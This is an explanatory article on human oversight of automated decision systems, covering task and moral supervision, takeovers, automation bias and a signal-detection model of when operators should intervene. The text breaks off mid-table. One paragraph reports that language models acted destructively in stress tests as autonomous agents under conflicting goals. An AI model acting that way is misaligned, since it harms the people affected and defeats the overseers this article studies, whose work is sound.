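# Human oversight of automated decisions: supervising performance, supervising fairness, and taking over control

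## The two things a human operator is asked to watch

Human oversight of automated decisions means putting a person, called the operator, in charge of a machine that acts or decides largely by itself, so that they can notice when it goes wrong and step in. Pilots do this with autopilots and control-room staff do it with power stations. Loan officers, recruiters and benefits caseworkers now do it with software that scores people. Operators usually have two things to watch. One is whether the system does its job correctly and safely. The other is whether it has reached a decision that is morally sensitive or unfair, which can happen even when every part of it works as its designers intended. When either goes wrong, the operator should take over.

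A surveillance drone can perform its task correctly and still treat someone unfairly. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone that searches an area for a person who behaves suspiciously or fits given criteria, profiles that person by classifying their appearance and movement, and warns them. Suppose the drone loses its target in a crowd and starts following somebody else in a similar coat. This is a malfunction that anyone can see by comparing the two faces. Now suppose the tracking is perfect, and the drone's rules cover anyone who lingers at a building entrance after dark. The drone follows its rules and profiles a woman who has been there for two hours because she has nowhere else to sleep, although it should have left her alone.

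### Task supervision and moral supervision

Van der Waa and colleagues define supervision as monitoring another team member, human or machine, for events that require intervention, without doing the work oneself. Task supervision, which they also call "work supervision", applies this to the job itself. A task supervisor would catch the drone that follows the wrong coat. Moral supervision is identifying a situation as morally sensitive, which means its moral dimensions are important enough to justify a slower and more involved kind of decision.

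Moral supervision has three parts, which the paper takes from Robert Sternberg's 2012 model of ethical reasoning. First, the operator has to recognise that there is a situation at all, which is hard when the woman in the doorway is the fortieth profile of the night. Second, the operator works out which moral dimensions are in play, in this case privacy, which profiling compromises, and safety, which may suffer if the drone profiles nobody. Third, the operator judges whether those dimensions matter enough to act on. For example, a few seconds of video is a minor intrusion, while a forceful warning to an innocent person is a serious one. Making the moral decision is a separate task, and a person could be good at spotting such cases but poor at settling them. If the operator misses a case, the drone carries on and so settles it by default.

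The paper's scenarios involve drones and surgical robots, but the definition extends easily to unfair decisions about loans or jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, includes judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's duties.

An operator's judgments about performance are usually easier to check than judgments about fairness. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, points out that an operator who oversees an autopilot serves a goal everyone shares, landing safely. A society has to argue out trade-offs between security and privacy, or between rival notions of fairness. The facts usually settle whether a task error occurred, so a trainer can score operators against them. But two careful operators could look at the woman in the doorway and disagree about what is fair.

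Some cases involve both performance and fairness. Rahwan imagines a credit-scoring system that turns down an adult because a clerk mistyped the applicant's age. This is a task error with an unfair result, and a person might spot it from the photograph. If the data were perfect but the score relied on a postcode that tracks ethnicity, the refusal could still be unfair, and the photograph would be little help. Unfairness can be case-level, visible in one decision or in a comparison of similar cases, or group-level, meaning unequal treatment of groups that shows only across many decisions. An operator who sees one file at a time can catch case-level unfairness. Gaube and colleagues assign group-level unfairness to longer-term oversight, which uses data aggregated over days or weeks.

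### Supervisory control, and where the operator stands

These arrangements are based on supervisory control, an engineering idea that Thomas Sheridan of MIT helped to develop from the 1960s. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explain the name by analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. On the strict definition, the operator sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer senses, acts and senses again without waiting for the operator.

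The operator works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan adds a sixth step, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervening.

The systems are complex, so the operator cannot follow everything and sees the process mostly through the computer's summaries. Engineers design those summaries around the task, so they can leave out details that matter for moral supervision. A screen built for tracking would show the drone's position and how well the target matches the criteria, but it might never show the blanket and the bags in the doorway.

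Writers on AI usually describe the operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to an early diagram by Sheridan and colleagues, in which a circuit of sensors and actuators widens to include a person, and notes that "on the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but need not. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this spatial image obscures the main point, which is what happens if the person does nothing. They call the person a gate if the system cannot proceed without the person, and a switch if it proceeds unless the person stops it. A machine that acts once a human approves has a gate, and one that allows a limited time for a veto and then acts has a switch. The difference can look small because an influential scale of automation levels places these two machines next to each other.

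Reviewing results afterwards is different again, because the decision has already taken effect.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What the operator can still change | With the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | The system waits | The decision at hand | No warning goes out until the operator agrees |
| Watching and intervening | The system goes ahead | The decision at hand, if there is time | The drone issues warnings by itself, and the operator can call one off |
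| Reviewing afterwards | The system has already acted | Future decisions | The operator reads the week's logs and changes the profiling rules |

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it. A person can influence the braking only in advance, by adjusting its settings. They also hold that a compulsory sign-off is still a gate even when it becomes routine, so the presence of a gate is not evidence that anyone reads what they are approving.

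*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of review after the fact. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before using it, and the course updated the assistant with it only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Eight people on one course is a small sample, but this uncertainty seems inherent in reviewing after the fact, because a later correction doesn't help the student who already got a bad answer. However, someone who reads many logs together can see group-level unfairness that an operator approving cases one by one will probably miss.

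### Taking over

In a takeover, the operator takes over control, or a decision, from the system. An override is smaller because the operator replaces only a single output with their own decision and leaves the system running. Sheridan and Hennessy's example of an override is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. The drone's operator overrides the system by cancelling one warning and takes over by flying the drone by hand.

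Most of the terms for timing a takeover come from driving research. A takeover request is the system's signal that the operator should take control. The time budget runs from that request to the moment the system can no longer handle the situation. Takeover time runs from the same request to the operator's first deliberate control input. Fallback is what the system does to reach a safe state if no one takes over, such as bringing a car to a stop. A good takeover requires a takeover time shorter than the time budget, but that isn't sufficient, since the first input may be wrong.

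The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had worked through much of this for industrial plants and aircraft before automated cars were on the road. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If failure comes within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable and failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. She noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has no time for this and works from minimal information.

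The terms "takeover" and "override" also fit moral problems, but "fallback" fits less well because there may be no neutral state to fall back to. A car stopped at the roadside is at least fairly safe. But a benefits system that suspends a doubtful claim until a caseworker is free leaves the claimant without money in the meantime, and a drone that stops profiling may miss an attack.

A second difference is whether the system initiates the takeover or the operator steps in unprompted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), says that a system that checks welfare claims, for example, should detect when income records conflict with declared income, alert an operator and, where necessary, transfer control. It also warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue if nobody has built in a mechanism for deferring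 to a person.

Moral problems are harder to handle because a system can alert the operator only to problems it can detect. The drone might measure that its lock on a target is weak, but it cannot measure whether a woman should be left alone unless it has some capacity for moral supervision. Van der Waa and colleagues consider giving the system that capacity as one way of dividing the work. Without it, the operator has to start every moral takeover unprompted.

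### Automation bias, complacency and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag.

Complacency is checking a system less often than its real failure rate warrants. It occurs when operators' manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

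A complacent drone operator has stopped looking at the video, while one with automation bias may look straight at the wrong coat and still believe the label on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Taking the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong looks especially risky in moral supervision, because a drone that cannot detect moral problems gives no warning whether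 or not there is one.

Bainbridge's paper explains why using a more skilled operator does not solve the problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rare and difficult situations, but automating the ordinary work removes the practice that would prepare the operator for them. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than average. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

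Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not force them to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment about three decades later, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

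Bainbridge's argument about fading skill is based on manual control and knowledge of a physical process. It is a reasonable guess that moral judgement fades in the same way, and a loan officer who no longer decides loans may well get worse at judging unusual applications. Another of her points applies more directly. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so no one can check in real time that it is following them correctly. A person can only judge whether its decisions are "acceptable". Bainbridge thought this an impossible task where the owner had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. The objection applies only partly to moral supervision, because people don't buy drones to get better judgements about privacy. But a lender may have bought a scoring system because it treats applicants more consistently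 than the staff did, and the staff then have the task Bainbridge thought impossible.

### Three aims for oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from a system less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person must be aware enough of the situation to take over safely.

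Error detection requires more of the operator, because the system may report high confidence in a wrong output. The operator has to identify the inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection problem, like finding a faint blip on a noisy radar screen. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an operator can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily the operator calls an output faulty. An operator who rejects every output will catch all the faulty ones through response bias alone, without being able to tell them from the sound ones.

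The most demanding aim is synergy, in which the operator corrects the faulty outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would separately. This standard also counts the damage operators do when they intervene wrongly. Sheridan's essay describes people as gradually coming to realise that the combination is superior. The EDPS lists the same belief as a flawed assumption, because a badly designed pairing can combine human slowness and bias with a machine's inflexibility. An experiment can settle whether the combination does better at task supervision by counting errors with and without the operator, but for moral supervision somebody first has to decide which of the drone's profiles were wrong, and people who disagree about privacy will disagree about the count.

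## Ways of dividing the watching between person and machine

Van der Waa and colleagues describe four ways for an operator to share the watching with a machine, which they call team design patterns. Each pattern specifies who does which work and what triggers a handover. The patterns differ mainly in how much moral competence the machine needs. An ordinary artificial agent has none, and they put most AI systems of 2020 in this class. A partial artificial moral agent can help a person notice or settle moral questions but cannot do all of this alone. A full artificial moral agent can do all of it alone, at least as well as a person.

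They apply the patterns to the surveillance drone and a surgical robot. Surgical robots at the time worked under a surgeon's direct remote control, so the example is an imagined later robot that carries out parts of an operation by itself.

### One operator watches everything

In the simplest pattern, "human moral decision maker", the machine does its task and the operator does both task supervision and moral supervision. The operator notices the moral problem, starts the takeover and makes the decision, and so has to see the problem coming early enough to halt the machine. The machine needs no moral competence, but it must be able to halt and resume at any time.

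Suppose the robot is operating on a patient's brain. The next step could cause brain damage, but abandoning the operation would greatly shorten the patient's life. The robot does not distinguish this step from the one before. The surgeon, who is also checking that the instruments cut where they should, has to notice the difference, stop the robot and decide whether to continue. If the surgeon is attending to a bleeding vessel at that moment, the robot will take the step without anyone having decided that the patient should run the risk.

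Van der Waa and colleagues predict that this pattern can fail through overload or underload. An operator with too many drones loses track of what each is doing, and the drones then profile and warn people too often or too seldom. Underload makes the operator drowsy or distracted, and the rare case that matters gets missed. The researchers count the operator's responsibility for every moral decision, including the missed ones, as an advantage. Holding the operator responsible for missed decisions seems fair only if the operator had a real chance of catching them, and the researchers warn that a badly applied version could turn the operator into an "ethical scapegoat".

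### The operator watches only for moral problems

"Supported moral decision-making" reduces the operator's load by dropping task supervision. The operator still has to notice the moral problem and interrupt the machine, but without having followed the task, they know too little to decide well. The machine therefore has to explain the situation and select what is morally relevant in it, which requires it to be a partial moral agent.

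In the surgical version, the surgeon interrupts the robot to deal with a complication that threatens the patient. The obvious remedy would conflict with what the patient said beforehand about quality of life, which the robot has on record. The robot reminds the surgeon, who might otherwise have fixed the complication on instinct, of the patient's decision and explains how each option would affect the patient's life afterwards.

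The surgeon also depends on the robot's explanation. If it puts the patient's refusal first and the chance of a good recovery last, the surgeon could decide before thinking the case through. Van der Waa and colleagues expect such bias to create a responsibility gap, where nobody can properly be held responsible for a harm. They also expect underload, since there is less to do between moral problems. But they concede that moral supervision alone may be as tiring as both kinds of supervision together, which would remove the reason for using the pattern.

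This pattern also leaves nobody to watch for malfunctions. If the drone follows the wrong coat, an operator who looks only for moral problems may never compare the faces. Some unfair decisions begin as task errors, as when an applicant is refused credit because of a mistyped age. An organisation using this pattern would need a second person or an automatic check for the task itself.

### The machine calls the operator in

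In "coactive moral decision-making", the operator is on standby and may be doing unrelated work while the machine handles both the task and the moral supervision. When the machine detects a morally sensitive situation, it starts the takeover, briefs the operator on the task and the moral context, and then helps make the decision, for example by ruling out some options or suggesting ones that resemble past decisions with good outcomes.

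The surgical robot would operate alone until it reached a decision that could affect the patient's quality of life in an unexpected way. It would then call the surgeon, who would join by remote control, possibly with some limits on what they may do, and receive a feed of information and the robot's reasoning.

One predicted failure is a slow handover, because a briefing takes time that a bleeding patient may not have. Another is bias, which can now enter through the briefing, the explanation and the joint decision. Van der Waa and colleagues also list the operator's inability to intervene in the machine's work. If the machine misses a moral problem, it does not alert the operator, and no one else is checking for such problems.

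For task problems, engineers have at least one principled way to decide when to call a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this technique, called conformal prediction. The machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one member, the machine proceeds. If it has several, a person picks from them, and on certain tasks this restricted choice makes the final decisions more accurate. The guarantee requires that a correct answer exist, so it is hard to see how to build an equivalent for the woman in the doorway, a case on which careful people disagree.

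### The machine decides

In "autonomous moral decision-making", people take part only before the machine operates. They state or reveal their values, and engineers build these into the machine's decision model. The machine then does the task and detects and resolves the moral problems itself, with no human takeover during operation. People return when somebody thinks their values should be elicited again.

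Van der Waa and colleagues see an advantage in tracing each moral decision back to a controlled elicitation of human values. But they warn that it may be impossible to elicit those values adequately, and that it is hard to know when to repeat the process as values change. They judged the whole pattern impossible with 2020 technology.

A limited form of value elicitation existed soon afterwards. Yildiz's master's thesis, *The Human in Command* (2021), studied a decision-support system from Councyl, a start-up at Delft University of Technology. Experts make a series of choices that require them to trade off criteria, and a statistical model infers how much weight they give each criterion. For a new case, the system shows the percentage of those experts who would go ahead. Yildiz surveyed users at a consulting company and two hospitals. They mostly felt autonomous when using the system, though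 they rated the importance of autonomy higher than the autonomy they experienced. There were too few respondents to validate the survey properly.

The system gives advice, but Yildiz notes that Councyl could develop it to carry out tasks on its own under human supervision. It would then weigh only the criteria that somebody had included in the choices. A drone model based on experts' choices about clothing, movement and time of day would not take homelessness into account, however carefully the experts had chosen.

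### Whether machines can now notice moral problems

Since 2020, large language models have made it much more plausible that a machine could do moral supervision. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. The models and members of the public answered questions about the same short stories, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. On twelve stories from earlier research, four of the models identified the relevant features better than the public did.

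The researchers suspected that these stories were too easy. A typical test story leaves out background clutter and uses words like "steal" or "lie", so the writer has already pointed out much of what matters. The researchers prepared twelve new stories without the loaded words and with the relevant facts buried in irrelevant detail, and had 586 people compare the answers. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The statistical estimates imply that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 53% of the time on the old stories and 41% on the new ones. The drop is modest, but the new stories are closer to an operator's job, since nothing in a video feed marks the blanket and bags as important. The researchers also made the comparison harder for the models by picking the best human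 answer to each story but using each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain the reversal.

Results from 2026 are more favourable, though mixed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reported new biases in models' moral reasoning when their prompts contained irrelevant material. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, then tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases, using the same distractors as well as irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. They compared the features each model listed for a clean case with those it listed for the noisy version, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with only 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Noise often changed how many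 features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A much smaller model fell to the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

Stable lists are not necessarily correct. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that always gave a stock answer would look perfectly stable, although the low similarity between unrelated cases makes this an unlikely explanation of their results. The larger problem for a standby operator is that the researchers selected every case for its moral content and asked the models to list moral features. A drone would have to detect the woman in the doorway without a prompt, while also tracking, and without calling the operator about the other thirty-nine people that night. The experiment does not measure false alarms, and a machine that found something morally relevant about everyone would call the operator constantly,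 recreating the overload that standby was meant to prevent.

Deciding a case well is harder than noticing one. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models and found that nearly all shift their judgements depending on the consequences, the emotional weight of a case and how close the people in it are to each other. These details sway people too, but a model that agreed with people on the plain version of a case did not necessarily shift as they did when the details changed. A designer who checked a machine against people's values only on plain cases could therefore be wrong about how it would treat others.

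*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints rather than one stable position, which weakens the claim that its decisions trace back to the values people gave it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which models that scored well on moral judgement acted destructively in stress tests when they worked as autonomous agents and faced conflicting goals or social pressure.

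A machine that recognises moral problems in written cases can no longer be called impossible. The standby pattern looks feasible for work based mostly on documents, such as benefit claims, provided someone measures what the machine misses. The autonomous pattern has much weaker support, because the machine must also act on what it recognises.

### What the operator needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to do it.

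Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An operator lacks it if the stop button does not work or the organisation ignores their objections. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which risks are imminent and which action would reduce them. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, such as overseeing an uneventful fleet of automated vehicles. Fitting intentions means that the operator wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the other three to mark down applicants of colour.

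On this account, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective operator is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This gives a test for scapegoating. If the surgeon could not have known that the robot was about to take a morally serious step, the surgeon was not responsible for it, whatever the job description says. The conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The four patterns do unequally well on them:

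| Pattern | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watches everything | Good, if the machine halts in time | Good with few machines, poor with many | Poor over long quiet periods | Pressure to finish the task may compete with fairness |
| Operator watches for moral problems | Good, if the machine halts in time | Depends on the machine's explanation | Poor over long quiet periods | Less conflict, since the operator has one duty |
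| Operator on standby | None until the machine calls | Limited to what the briefing conveys | Better, since there is no long watch | Other work may seem more urgent |
| Machine decides | Only over the next elicitation | Only through records of past decisions | Needed only when people set or review the values | Depends on whose values the designers elicit |

The table suggests that standby makes the operator's work less monotonous but reduces their causal power. Designers could restore some of that power by letting the operator halt the machine at will and by sending them a random sample of the cases the machine did not flag. The sample would also show how often the machine misses something.

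To counter biased explanations, Sterz and colleagues suggest that people form their own view of a case before they see the system's output, because an early figure or recommendation draws attention to whatever agrees with it. A loan officer could work this way, but a surgeon faced with a sudden complication probably could not. Sterz and colleagues are wary of requiring operators to write a report after each override. The requirement may make people more careful, or it may lead them to accept a bad output because they can't think how to justify rejecting it.

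### Control without a person at every decision

The conditions of Sterz and colleagues concern the person. A related theory, meaningful human control, also covers how the system behaves. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it was used to demand that humans, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that neither policy-makers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because the person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, may have too little information, or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

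They based their theory on the work of the free-will philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, and proposed two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, add that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. For example, someone supervising an automated car would not qualify without knowing the traffic rules.

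They explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature, whatever the humidity, so it tracks temperature. The drone's rule about people who linger after dark tracks time and place. The people who wrote the rule presumably wanted to stop burglars, but the drone would treat a burglar and a woman with nowhere to sleep the same way. It therefore fails the tracking condition, even if it never loses a target. It might still pass the tracing condition if the person who approved the rule understood what it would do to homeless people.

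Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe a hiring system that scores candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. It learned from current employees' videos and annual appraisals. The employer wants a more diverse staff, but a system trained this way may well track whatever past appraisers rewarded. Neither the employer nor the candidate receives an explanation of the scores, so it is also hard to find anyone with the understanding that tracing requires.

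Neither condition requires a person to take part in every decision, so a machine that decides alone could in principle meet both. Both could also go unmet even when an operator approves every output. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that their patterns with continuous human supervision allow meaningful human control directly, and that the standby and autonomous patterns allow it indirectly.

To make the theory usable, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties for designers to aim at. People and machines should have compatible representations of the situation. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. What the machine does should be explicitly linked to people who know they are morally responsible for it. The remaining property is a moral operational design domain. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which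 an automated system may drive, and the human driver is responsible outside them. A moral version would also specify the morally loaded situations the system may handle. This could make the standby pattern easier to build, because a machine can detect some boundaries without moral judgement. For example, a drone could refer to its operator everyone who stays in one place for more than an hour, a crude rule that would have covered the woman in the doorway.

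### Single cases, group patterns and the rules

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among several people, rather than between one person and one machine, in at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people such as developers follow the system over many cases and retrain it, redesign it or change how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining because of patients' reports. One person can work in more than one layer, and people in one layer can pass problems to another.

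In their hiring example, applicants record answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The transcription gets worse when the sound is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. A bad transcript can lower the rating, so suitable applicants may lose an interview because of their microphone and accent.

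A hiring manager oversees individual cases. A tool warns the manager about sound quality and transcription errors. The manager also listens for accents that might mislead the system, and can ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for group patterns on a dashboard of fairness measures and benchmarks, including shifts in the ratings of different subgroups, and can warn the others or stop the rating module. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the others report are fairness problems, and can also stop the module and suggest solutions.

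The manager cannot do the technician's job by reading files more carefully, because group-level unfairness is not visible in single files. The next section shows how to calculate the number of cases needed to establish it. The technician can see that ratings have shifted but may be unable to tell that a particular applicant deserved better. The case for assigning the two jobs to separate people is strong here because they use different information.

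### Splitting the two kinds of supervision between people

Assigning duties to separate people can also resolve conflicts between those duties. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair rating is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager has to neglect one duty. Someone whose only task is fairness avoids this conflict and may also have more time and better training for that task.

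When two people share oversight, each may rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers when they wrote out the roles and decision thresholds for the hiring example. In their air traffic control example, they list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a possible cause of failure. These findings come from researchers filling in a planning template, so they show that a design that looks sensible can have this problem, but not how often it causes harm.

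The manager, the technician and the compliance officer could all behave reasonably, given what they believe about each other, and still leave a problem uncorrected. Suppose an applicant with a strong accent gets a low rating, and the transcript's error rate is just below the warning threshold. The manager assumes that the technician would have stopped the module if accents were a serious problem. The technician sees slightly lower ratings for non-native speakers and assumes that managers are correcting the bad transcripts. The compliance officer, who assesses reported problems, receives no report.

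Having one person supervise task performance and another supervise the moral side of the same case looks riskier than separating the review of single cases from the review of group patterns. The bad transcript is both a task error and a cause of unfairness. A task supervisor might dismiss a few wrong words as normal noise, while a moral supervisor who sees only a plausible rating has no reason to check the transcript. If the workload makes the split necessary, both people should at least see the same evidence. Van der Waa and colleagues leave open how well their patterns work in practice, and later experiments have tested some of them.

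Overlapping duties are a partial defence. According to Sterz and colleagues, two people can both be responsible for the same risk if each has the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it. The duties in the hiring example overlap only partly, because the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the module but the manager can only set aside the current applicant's rating. A manager who finds ten bad transcripts in a week has to report them and hope that somebody acts. It would help to name one person who must answer such reports by a fixed date, and to let the manager suspend the ratings until then.

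## Deciding when the operator should take over

An operator rarely knows for certain that a decision is wrong, and usually has to judge whether a suspicion is strong enough to act on. Acting on every doubt wastes time and undoes good decisions, but waiting for proof lets bad ones through. How strong the suspicion should be depends on how well the operator can tell good decisions from bad ones, and on whether they would do any better than the machine.

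### Oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Like Gaube and colleagues, they propose using signal detection theory to study error detection.

The operator either flags a decision or lets it pass. Flagging a faulty decision is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a sound decision is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. If the drone is about to warn the woman in the doorway, calling off the warning is a hit. If the person in the doorway is a burglar, calling it off is a false alarm.

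Each case gives the operator some evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies, because some sound decisions look odd and some faulty ones look normal. In the simplest version of the theory, the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for sound decisions and a second bell curve, with the same width but a higher mean, for faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the operator can only guess.

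The operator flags a case when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. The position of the criterion measures the operator's response bias. A low criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the centres of the two evidence distributions, one for cases that should be flagged and one for cases that should not.

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why sensitivity and criterion should be measured separately. Women are more likely than men to attribute a bad outcome for a woman to discrimination. Experience may have made them better at recognising it, which would mean higher sensitivity, or led them to expect it more often and so need less evidence, which would mean a lower criterion. Counting how many cases each group flags cannot distinguish between these explanations. A researcher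 has to show people many fair and unfair decisions and compare hits with false alarms. Earlier studies of discrimination rarely did this, and most presented only a few scenarios, often just one.

The distinction also matters when trying to improve oversight. Telling operators to be more vigilant may only lower their criterion, which would produce more hits but also more false alarms. Sensitivity depends heavily on the evidence. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and then whether the operator can pick them out. If the drone's screen never shows the blanket and the bags, the operator's sensitivity to that problem is close to zero, however hard they look.

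### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them faulty, and an operator reviews every one with a neutral criterion. If the operator's sensitivity is 2, the criterion lies one standard deviation from the centre of each curve, so they flag 84% of the faulty decisions and 16% of the sound ones. They catch about 84 of the 100 faulty decisions but also flag about 1,570 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about one flag in twenty is correct.

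With a sensitivity of 0.5, the operator catches about 60 faults, compared with 50 for someone who flips a coin for each decision. The operator also raises about 3,970 false alarms, so about one flag in 67 is correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an operator decides when to take over. An operator who never flags anything is right 99% of the time, while the one with a sensitivity of 2 is right only 84% of the time. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing two operators who both flag cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that interface design can change how much evidence people demand, even when they have expertise in the subject, and therefore which errors they make, while their overall performance looks the same.

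A neutral criterion is seldom the best one, though it is convenient for an example. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how the best criterion depends on the frequency of faults and the benefits and harms of each outcome. For an operator, these benefits and harms depend on what a takeover would achieve.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

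A simple rule illustrates the choice. Let p be the chance that the decision in front of the operator is faulty, and q the chance that the operator, having taken over, makes a better decision in time. B is the harm that a successful takeover avoids, and C is the cost of a needless one. The operator should take over when

p × q × B > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the harm that the operator can expect to avoid, and the right side is the expected waste. Suppose that p is 0.05, roughly the chance that a flag is right in the first example above, and that B is 100 and C is 2. The right side is then 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, and taking over is worthwhile if q is above 0.38. For example, the left side is 4.5 when q is 0.9, but only 1.5 when q is 0.3.

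The machine is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and the harm at stake is the same, but when q is 0.3 the operator is too unlikely to help to justify a takeover. A driver who has two seconds to look up and understand the road may be in this position, and experiments have measured how long drivers need. Doing nothing still carries an expected harm of 0.05 × 100, or 5, so the system needs a fallback. A fallback that always avoided the harm would be worth using as long as a needless use did less than about 5.3 in harm, which is more than twice the harm of a needless takeover. Stopping a car on a quiet road might meet that condition, but suspending a benefit claim might not.

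Rearranging the rule also gives the criterion an operator should use, which is to take over when p exceeds C ÷ (C + q × B). This threshold is about 2.2% when q is 0.9 and about 6.3% when q is 0.3. The table applies the 2.2% threshold to the 10,000 decisions. The net benefit is 90 for each fault caught (0.9 × 100) minus 2 for each false alarm.

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms | Net benefit |
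|---|---|---|---|---|
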